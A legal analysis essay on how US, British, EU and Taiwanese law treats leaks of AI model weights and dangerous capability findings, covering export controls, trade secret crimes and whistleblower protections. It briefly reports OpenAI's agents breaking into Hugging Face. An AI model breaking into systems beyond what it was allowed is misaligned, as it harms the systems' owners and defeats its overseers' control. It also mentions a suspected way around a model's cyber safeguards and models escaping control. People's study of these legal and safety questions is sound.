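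The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still in the regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits the government for Congress, concluded that the rule remained legally in effect and that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

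The Bureau of Industry and Security finally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that nobody had ever enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the changes remove ECCN 4E091. The removal is already in force, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. As of 5 December 2026, ECCN 4E091 has no direct replacement.

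An engineer who sent covered weights abroad between May 2025 and November 2026 may technically have broken the rule. A prosecutor would have trouble bringing that case, because the government had announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the general export regulations. Sending them to an embargoed country such as Iran, or to a company on the Entity List, usually requires a licence. The departing engineer could therefore commit an export offence by taking the weights to a listed Chinese company, but probably not to a start-up in France.

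### The order against two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department can also send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before sharing Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 with any foreign national anywhere, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The letter cited the department's powers over emerging technologies and a rule that lets it require licences by notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

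The dispute began with a capability finding. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with cyber tasks such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

DW reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted it after the company agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that exports of the models, including deemed exports, no longer needed a licence.

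Letting someone use a model probably doesn't count as exporting it. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review argues that the letter targeted the models themselves and identified no specific controlled outputs. The bureau has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the bureau has long allowed foreigners to use software on an American server if they can't download it and receive no code or controlled technology.

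These doubts concern customers who type questions into a model and never receive its weights. They would not help someone who copied the weights to another country, which is an export under any interpretation. The essay also suggests that the department could have put the models on the control list. The department may therefore be able to restore a control like ECCN 4E091 without a new act of Congress.

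### Proposals for a new category

Proposals so far have mostly covered AI technology in general, and no bill in Congress appears to create a secrecy category specifically for capability findings. The ENFORCE Act, which House members introduced in 2024, would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to control exports of AI systems. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning AI technology exports to China and imports from China, with penalties taken from export control law. Neither bill appears to have become law.

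A broader idea is to classify some AI research, whoever produces it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines the legal risks of doing this and of licensing AI models. It cites aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear regulation as examples for licensing, and warns policymakers to consider constitutional challenges before they legislate.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, partly recognises danger as a reason for secrecy. It lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish when this is necessary to protect public safety or national security. But it does not require them to withhold the information, and an employee who leaks the redacted text commits no offence under it.

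The strongest argument for a new offence is the risk of a leak by an evaluator. A working procedure for making a pathogen may have no lawful buyer, the company that produced it may have no government contract, and the person who leaks it may have been authorised to read it. A law modelled on the rules for Safeguards Information could punish that person without proof of profit or a break-in. It would also give developers and outside evaluators the same duties, which might make companies more willing to share their most dangerous results.

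Such a law would be hard to write precisely. Weapon design is a fairly narrow branch of physics, whereas information that could help someone do great harm with biology or computers includes textbooks, vaccine research and ordinary bug reports. A list of named pathogens and specific production steps would give people fairer warning of what the law restricts, but it would not cover anything a model discovered that nobody had thought to list.

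The First Amendment is another obstacle, because courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block speech before it is published. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it gave officials too much discretion with too little oversight by courts. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules.

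Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. An article in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech because they model expressive activity. On that view, a law restricting them would have to pass the strictest constitutional test.

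Rozenshtein has the better argument about a file that nobody can read, but a court could still find that some restrictions on weights affect speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* concedes this while defending safety laws in general. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes building speech protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for courts to settle the question.

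Capability findings have a stronger claim to free-speech protection than weights do, because transcripts and reports are written for people to read. A new secrecy law would therefore be most open to challenge where it covered these findings, which is also where existing law leaves the largest gap. The law would be easier to defend if it punished only people who had agreed to keep the findings secret, and harder to defend if it let the government stop a newspaper from printing them.

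Secrecy would also slow safety research. Researchers can't repair a weakness they aren't allowed to know about, and many of them are foreign nationals who might not get a clearance. Anthropic briefly experienced this under the order of June 2026, when its own foreign employees lost access to its newest models.

Finally, a developer that decided which findings were hazardous could use the label to hide a failed test that would embarrass it. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, and a new law could do the same for developers. The law could also protect only the working details, leaving people free to reveal that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

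Judge Warren relied on a similar distinction when he decided the public could debate the hydrogen bomb without knowing how to build one. Morland disagreed because he thought technical secrecy kept citizens from questioning weapons policy at all. His objection partly applies to AI too. If a developer denies that its model is dangerous, an employee who can't show anyone the transcript has only their word against the company's, unless an independent body has the right to read it.

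## Disclosures the law protects: whistleblowers, the press and researchers

An employee who shows an official a dangerous transcript already has some protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added section 1833(b), which gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to the government or to a lawyer. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley proposed the immunity in an amendment. The law firm Troutman quotes its purpose as ensuring that employers "cannot bully whistleblowers" by threatening to sue them for trade secret theft.

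### Telling an official or a lawyer

The whistleblower immunity in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter covers criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law. To qualify, a person must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Wallerstein and Stabile note in *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* that the immunity has already defeated a claim under state law.

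Some of these conditions are easy to meet. Any individual can use the immunity, including an outside evaluator's staff, and a suspicion is enough even if it turns out to be wrong. Before 2016 the section covered only reports to a public body with authority over the violation, but it now covers reports to any American official. The disclosure can also be indirect, so an employee may be able to send the file through a whistleblower organisation that passes it on in confidence. A separate provision lets people include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal.

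The word "solely" is a risk for anyone with mixed motives. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had carried boxes of documents out of the office and given them to his lawyer. Loftus claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it was not yet clear what the documents contained or whether he would use them only to investigate a violation. An employee could therefore have to pay for months of litigation before a court accepted the immunity.

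Section 1833(b) also gives no protection outside trade secret law, and it expressly preserves liability for "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". An employee who borrows a manager's login could still face a hacking charge, even if they show what they find only to the state attorney general. The immunity would not stop a prosecution under the Espionage Act either.

### When the danger is legal

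The worried employee's main difficulty is that the disclosure must concern a suspected violation of law. No general federal law forbids a company from training a model that can help someone make a pathogen. If the developer has told no lies and broken no rule, an employee who reports the danger is not reporting a violation. Even when the employee does suspect a violation, a journalist is not a listed recipient, and giving a journalist material to publish is not a disclosure in confidence.

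AI employees have complained about this gap for some time. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

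State laws on frontier AI have narrowed the gap, partly by making it illegal to hide a danger. California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Suppose a developer publishes a report saying its model gives no useful help with biological weapons, but an employee has a transcript that shows otherwise. The employee now suspects a violation of law, so section 1833(b) should apply if they give the transcript to the attorney general in confidence.

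If the developer has described the risk accurately and decided to release the model anyway, the employee has no violation to report. Section 1832 probably would not apply to the employee, but the developer could still bring a civil claim if the transcript is a trade secret.

### What the newer laws add

Most whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish someone for making a report, but they do not necessarily protect that person from liability under other laws. Section 1833(b) does provide such protection from liability under trade secret law.

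| Law | Status | Who can rely on it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1833(b) | In force since May 2016 | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | An official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A frontier developer's employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
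| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Employees and independent contractors, current or former | An AI-related violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or people with authority inside the company |

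California's SB 53 bars a frontier developer from using a contract to stop a covered employee making a protected report (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticizes the law's whistleblower protections but welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the law's starting date.

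SB 53's whistleblower protections cover few people. They exclude an engineer who finds an alarming result but is not responsible for safety incidents, though California's older whistleblower law still protects that engineer's reports of illegal conduct. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Employees of outside evaluators are not covered either. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which could matter to staff who test models for a government agency.

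The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A transcript with a working pathogen procedure should meet this test. A warning about weak containment, given before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, might not have met it, because few people would have predicted harm on that scale.

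New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers removed them from the original bill. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, the act forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so employees will have another possible violation to report once it takes effect.

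New York's general whistleblower law may protect AI employees better than SB 53 does. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger does not threaten a catastrophe (Case Western Reserve University, *NY Whistleblower Law*, 2025). It also covers former employees and independent contractors (Justia, *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition*, 2022). Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include an imminent and serious danger.

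### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the federal bill, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action after the bill was referred to the Senate's health, education and labour committee that day. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The whistleblower protections do not appear to have become law by 5 December 2026.

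The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would let an employee who suffered retaliation complain to the Labor Department, and go to court if the department has not decided within 180 days. An employee who wins would get their job back, with double back pay. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away. Senator Chuck Grassley argues that nondisclosure and severance agreements discourage people from coming forward. Twenty-two groups signed a letter backing the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

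The bill would also help protect model weights, because it covers reports of poor security. An engineer could tell a regulator that former contractors still have access to the weights, and the company could not lawfully fire the engineer for it.

However, the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and it does not amend section 1833(b). A developer could argue that giving a regulator a trade secret was unlawful because the danger broke no existing law. The employee would answer that the bill classifies failing to respond to a serious danger as an "AI violation". That answer is somewhat persuasive, but the bill does not forbid such a failure. Congress could remove the doubt by extending section 1833(b) to reports of a substantial and specific danger.

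A competing proposal, the Great American AI Act, could weaken the state protections. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bipartisan bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Sayidali and colleagues note that the bill has its own whistleblower protections. Whether the freeze would cover SB 53's employment provisions would depend on the final wording.

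### Redacted safety reports

Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies redact the safety documents they must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is almost the same as California's. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

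Public safety is a separate ground for redaction, so a developer can withhold a pathogen procedure without claiming that it has commercial value. Neither law requires an official to approve redactions in advance, so an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has removed an embarrassing score and called it a trade secret. If the redaction was not necessary, the published document may break the law, and the employee could report that. California exempts employees' reports to the attorney general from public records requests, which makes it easier to disclose the redacted text in confidence.

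### A newspaper that prints a finding

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) is the main authority on publishing information that someone else obtained illegally. An unknown person intercepted a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union. One of them said that if the school board did not raise its pay offer, they would have to go to board members' homes and "blow off their front porches". Someone left a recording of the call in the mailbox of a local opponent of the union, who gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host. Vopper played it on air, and the two officials sued under the federal and state wiretap laws.

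The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Vopper. He had taken no part in the interception, had obtained the tape lawfully and had broadcast something of public concern. The Court held that the First Amendment protected the broadcast even though Vopper had reason to know that the interception was illegal. Two of the six, Justices Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, wrote separately to stress how narrow the ruling was. They gave weight to the speakers' threats to other people's safety.

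A newspaper that prints a leaked memo saying that a model failed its biological safety tests has a strong defence under *Bartnicki*, because the public has an obvious interest in the danger and the newspaper did not steal the memo. The newspaper would lose much of that protection if its reporter had told an employee of the developer how to copy the files. The Court also left open whether the government could punish the disclosure of "trade secrets or domestic gossip or other information of purely private concern". A developer would rely on that passage, but a finding about mass casualties is hardly of purely private concern, even if a competitor would pay for it.

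Courts' hostility to prior restraints also helps newspapers. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop Robert Lane from publishing confidential Ford documents on his website, although Lane knew employees had leaked them in breach of their duty of secrecy. The judge thought Ford had probably shown a violation of trade secret law, but held that an injunction would be unconstitutional.

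The newspaper would have a weaker case for printing a working procedure than for printing a memo about risk. It can tell readers that the model produced a procedure without printing the steps. If it printed them, the concern for physical safety that helped Vopper would count against it, and the *Progressive* case shows that a judge might grant an injunction to stop publication.

*Bartnicki* protects the recipient of a leak but not its source. The developer could therefore sue an employee who broke a promise of secrecy, even if the newspaper goes unpunished, but it would first have to identify the employee. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple tried to find out who had leaked plans for an unreleased music product to two news websites. A California appeals court held that the state's protections for journalists' sources covered the websites, and it refused to assume that trade secrets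 are never newsworthy.

### A website that hosts weights

A website that hosts leaked weights can make the first part of Vopper's argument, since it did not steal them. Public concern is harder to establish, because people can debate the leak or the model's danger without having a copy of the model. California's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), an earlier stage of the dispute over the DVD program. It distinguished *Bartnicki* because the technical details of DVD encryption added little to public debate, and held that the First Amendment would allow an injunction if the information was really a trade secret.

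The host may have a better defence in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from civil liability for what their users post. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, but Congress provided that the civil part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not count as a law "pertaining to intellectual property" for the purposes of other Acts. In *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018), a federal court in Massachusetts relied on that provision to dismiss a federal trade secret claim over an anonymous review on the jobs site Glassdoor.

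A developer may therefore be unable to sue a site such as Hugging Face under the federal Act merely because a user uploaded stolen weights there. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal charges, so a site that knew the weights were stolen and kept them to attract paying customers could still be prosecuted under section 1832. A site that uploaded the file itself would also lose the civil protection.

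### Whether weights and procedures are speech

The argument that weights are protected speech starts from cases about source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Supporters can add that researchers study weights to learn how models work and publish their findings. Rozenshtein, however, thinks weights mainly instruct a machine.

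Even if a court accepted that weights were speech, the government could probably restrict people from posting stolen ones. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a magazine that had posted the same DVD program as Bunner. The Second Circuit agreed that the code was speech but found that Congress had targeted what the code made a computer do, not any idea it expressed. The court therefore asked only whether the restriction served a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A ban on distributing stolen weights would have a good chance of passing that test, because it would apply regardless of the views expressed in the model's output. A ban on publishing open weights would be harder to defend, because it would also restrict developers who wanted to share their own work.

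People can read hazardous procedures, so the dispute over them is about how much danger justifies a restriction. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A newspaper or a worried employee would not have that intention, so *Rice* is weak support for punishing them.

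The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a broader rule in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). He would generally protect information that might help criminals, unless it could cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack. That exception would cover a complete pathogen procedure but not a report that a model can produce one. This distinction seems sensible, though no court appears to have adopted it for AI outputs.

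### Researchers who find a danger themselves

Outside researchers are in a stronger position than insiders if they discover a capability by testing a public model. Section 1839(6) excludes independent discovery from its definition of improper means, so the developer can't claim the result merely because its own staff had already found it and kept it secret.

The remaining risks come from the terms of service and the hacking laws. Under its 2022 charging policy, the Justice Department tells prosecutors not to bring federal hacking charges over good-faith security research. The department defines such research as work on a security flaw or vulnerability, and the fact that a model will explain virology may not count as one. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers, or close their accounts,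 if they follow rules for responsible disclosure. A company can adopt that proposal without new legislation, but it can also decide which researchers to trust.

### Silenced warnings and dangerous details

Stronger secrecy law could deter people with good reason to speak. Sayidali and colleagues argue that employees see AI's risks first, and that Congress should not wait for a catastrophe before protecting them. They favour the federal bill's danger standard over California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If an offence is vaguely defined, an employee who can't tell whether it covers a memo will probably keep quiet.

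Weak secrecy law also has a drawback. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that if scientists identify a virus capable of causing a pandemic and publish its genome, thousands of people could make it. He proposed screening all synthetic DNA orders and a treaty against experiments that look for such viruses. A model that produces the same knowledge during a safety test creates a similar hazard.

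*A Right to Warn* accepts part of this concern. It asks companies to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It agrees that employees should use this channel first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. It also asks companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other methods have failed.

Their approach suits scores and internal memos, where a leak may embarrass a company but seldom helps an attacker. It is too permissive for working procedures, which should go only to people able to assess them safely, even if the first official told does nothing. The employee could then take the transcript to another agency or to Congress, and tell the press only that the danger exists. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect the employee for talking to the press, even if they revealed no technical detail.

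## How Britain, the European Union and Taiwan draw the line

An employee who takes proof of a danger to a newspaper would have better protection in much of Europe than in California. Britain, the European Union and Taiwan define a trade secret much as American law does, but they have different criminal offences and exceptions. To compare them, this section assumes that the developer in the five test cases is a local company, not an American one.

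### Trade secrets and foreign powers in Britain

Section 2 of Britain's *National Security Act 2023*, in force since December 2023, makes it a crime to obtain, copy, keep or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power without authorisation. The maximum sentence is 14 years, one year less than for economic espionage under section 1831.

A trade secret under section 2 is information that experts in the field don't generally know. It must have "industrial, economic or commercial value" that would fall if they learned it, and it must be information that its holder could reasonably be expected to protect. The holder need not actually have protected it, so a security lapse that could end an American developer's trade secret protection would not help a thief in Britain.

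Military value doesn't count under section 2, so a production step that only makes a pathogen deadlier doesn't qualify. A developer also can't rely on the customers it would lose over a bad test result, because the information itself must lose value.

The thief must know that the conduct is unauthorised, or know enough that they ought to realise it. A signed confidentiality agreement will usually be enough to prove this. The prosecutor must also prove either that the thief acted for or on behalf of a foreign power, and knew or ought to have known this, or that the thief intended to benefit a foreign power, even if nobody can say which one.

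The words "ought reasonably to know" matter when a recruiter lies. An engineer who believes the buyer is a private consultancy is not guilty under section 1831. A British jury could convict the same engineer if the consultancy paid in cash, asked only about military uses and refused to name its clients.

The Act defines a foreign power as a foreign government, its agencies or its governing party, such as the Chinese Communist Party. The definition does not mention state-owned companies, whereas section 1831 covers organisations that a government substantially controls. A British prosecutor therefore has to show that such a company was acting for the state, or that the thief meant the state to benefit. To address this, a bill that the House of Commons sent to the Lords in June 2026 would let ministers designate organisations involved in hostile activity. The Home Office's *National Security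 (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) give the example of a state-backed company that facilitates espionage. Stealing a trade secret for a designated organisation would be the same offence as stealing it for a government.

The foreign intruder plainly violates section 2. The section applies even if the intruder acts from abroad, as long as a British person or company holds the secret, so it would protect weights that Google DeepMind's British company controls. The engineer who leaves for a rival start-up does not violate it, because no foreign power is involved.

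The ideological leaker probably doesn't either. A prosecutor could point out that foreign governments are virtually certain to download the weights, and English courts let juries infer intention from such certainty. But Parliament wrote "knows or ought reasonably to know" into other parts of the Act and required intention here. It presumably wanted to punish people who are trying to help a foreign state, and most ideological leakers are not.

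### Protected information

Section 1 of the same Act has no value test and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It applies to "protected information", which means anything to which access is restricted, or would reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. Under the Act, information includes "tactics, techniques and procedures", which describes much of what a transcript contains.

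British law does not require the government to own the information or hold a copy, whereas judges have mostly limited the US Espionage Act to secrets that the government keeps. Suppose a British developer restricts access to a pathogen transcript because publishing it could kill people. A prosecutor could argue that the law applies because the developer acted to protect the public. The defence would reply that a company guards its files to protect its business, and that protecting the safety of the United Kingdom is the state's job. The prosecutor seems to have the better argument about a pathogen, since anyone would expect access to such a transcript to be restricted, but no court appears to have decided the point.

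Section 1 requires the same foreign link as section 2. The defendant must also have had a purpose that they knew, or ought to have known, was prejudicial to Britain's safety or interests. A defendant who thinks the disclosure is good for the country can't count on that as a defence. *Chandler v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1964) concerned similar words in an older Act. The House of Lords refused to let anti-nuclear protesters who had planned to block an airbase argue that disarmament would benefit Britain.

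An evaluator's employee who sells the transcript to a foreign intelligence officer could also face a charge under section 3, which carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. That section punishes conduct likely to materially help a foreign intelligence service with its activities in Britain, or with activities elsewhere that harm British interests. The information doesn't have to be secret or valuable. If the employee posts the transcript on a public website instead, none of these three sections fits well.

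### Leaks from the AI Security Institute

Britain also has the Official Secrets Act 1989, which covers leaks by officials. It remains in force, although the Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023) lists the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939 as repealed. The 1989 Act applies to Crown servants and government contractors, requires no link to a foreign power and carries up to two years in prison. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff are Crown servants. Outside evaluators that test models for the institute under contract are government contractors, as are their employees who do the work.

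The 1989 Act covers only certain subjects. Its defence section applies to damaging disclosures about the armed forces, their equipment and plans, and supplies needed in wartime. A finding that a model can break into a military network might qualify, but the same finding about a civilian hospital's network probably would not. Another section covers information about security or intelligence, which could include results that the institute obtained with the intelligence agencies' help.

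Section 4, on crime, may suit hazardous findings best, although Parliament probably had police operations in mind when it passed it. It applies to information whose disclosure results in an offence, or would be likely to. A working procedure for attacking a company's servers or growing a pathogen fits that description. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone had classified the transcript or would pay for it. The employee has a defence if they neither knew nor had reasonable cause to believe that the disclosure would have this effect, but someone whose job was to assess the danger would find that difficult to argue.

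A bare score is different because knowing that a model passed a test of biological skill does not by itself help anyone commit a crime. Section 4 therefore comes close to separating dangerous details from warnings about danger, though only for people who work for the government.

An official charged under section 4 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 can't argue in defence that the disclosure was in the public interest. The House of Lords ruled on this in *R v. Shayler* (2002), the case of a former officer of the security service MI5 who gave documents to a newspaper in 1997. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended adding a public interest defence, but Parliament has not done so.

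British employment law protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger is legal. The conditions are stricter for telling a journalist than for telling a regulator. This protection does not apply if the disclosure is a crime, so an institute employee who reveals a working procedure could be fired and imprisoned, while a developer's employee who reports the same danger to a regulator would still be protected.

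### The European directive on trade secrets

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 gives member states a common set of civil rules. Information qualifies as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. This definition, set out in the directive's articles, is close to the American one, but the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, define value more broadly. Under Recital 14, information should count as valuable if, for example, its theft would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete.

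On that view, a bad test result could be a trade secret because releasing it would drive customers away. The US Supreme Court treated a similar loss in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* as unrelated to the secret's value. A European court could still reach the American result, because recitals help to interpret a directive but can't override its articles. Even under the recital, a pathogen procedure is harder to protect as a trade secret, because its release could do the most harm to people outside the company.

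The directive may also help a developer whose weights a rival has already used. It makes selling "infringing goods" unlawful if the seller knew or should have known that the goods benefit significantly from a stolen secret. A start-up that deleted the stolen weights but kept a second model trained on the stolen model's outputs could be liable for selling that second model. A court would first have to decide whether a model that customers use over the internet counts as goods.

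Under Article 5 of the directive, a court must reject a claim against someone who disclosed a trade secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Another exception protects free expression, including by the press. Unlike the American immunity, the European exception can cover a disclosure to a journalist. The words "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" would also be redundant if they meant only illegal acts.

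The EU's AI Act makes it harder for a developer to argue that releasing a dangerous model after careful thought involves no wrongdoing. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that ignores evidence of such a risk may be breaking the law. An employee who reports the breach can rely on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which offers stronger protection than anything available in the United States. The directive permits disclosure to the public if the authorities fail to act on a report, or if the danger is imminent or manifest, and it treats a trade secret disclosed under its conditions as lawfully disclosed.

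### Confidentiality under the AI Act

The AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers and evaluate their models, using outside experts if it wishes. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. This duty protects trade secrets, source code and "public and national security interests". An authority that holds a pathogen transcript must therefore keep it confidential even if it has no commercial value. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete the data when they no longer need it.

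Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the people who enforce the Act, including the experts they appoint. It does not bind an evaluator that a developer hires privately, and it creates no crime. An official who leaks a transcript faces discipline at work and any penalty under the relevant country's criminal law. In Germany, for instance, an official who leaks a secret and so endangers important public interests can go to prison for up to five years.

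The Trade Secrets Directive also leaves criminal penalties to the member states, which have made very different choices. German law allows up to three years in prison for trade secret theft, or five in serious cases, such as when the thief knows the secret will be used abroad. The thief must have acted for competitive purposes, out of self-interest, to benefit a third party or to harm the owner. A German court could therefore convict an ideological leaker who wanted to damage the developer, even if the leaker did not intend the economic benefit that section 1832 requires.

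France has no general crime of trade secret theft, though employees who reveal their employer's manufacturing secrets can receive two years in prison. In May 2025 the Netherlands extended its espionage law to people who pass sensitive information to a foreign government knowing that this could endanger important Dutch interests. The information need not be a state secret or have a price, and the usual maximum sentence is eight years. An employee of a Dutch evaluator could face that charge for giving a pathogen transcript to a foreign agent, but not for publishing it.

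### Taiwan's protected technologies

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to treat some trade secrets as a matter of national security. The government publishes a list of "national core key technologies", chosen because their loss would seriously damage national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. Stealing a trade secret involving a listed technology for a foreign state, or for an organisation it controls, carries five to twelve years in prison. Stealing one to use it abroad carries three to ten years, and prosecutors don't need to show that a foreign government was involved.

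The first convictions under these provisions concerned TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of computer chips. Chen Li-ming, an engineer, left TSMC for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the local subsidiary of a Japanese chip equipment maker. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that from 2023 to 2025 he repeatedly asked TSMC employees for confidential information that would help his new employer win orders. According to Domino Theory's *Former TSMC Engineer Gets 10 Years for Chip Secrets Theft*, a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, met him in August 2023 in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. Wu used a work laptop to open a file containing secrets of the two-nanometre process, TSMC's most advanced at the time.

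On 27 April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 14. The court also sentenced TSMC engineers Chen Wei-chieh to six years, Wu to three and Ko Yi-ping to two, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. It convicted Tokyo Electron Taiwan of failing to supervise its employee and fined it NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million). TVBS News reports that the court suspended the fine for three years, on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury.

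Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on 30 July, which made their sentences final. Wu and Ko had not appealed. The only appeal then still pending was from Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee who had received a ten-month suspended sentence for destroying evidence.

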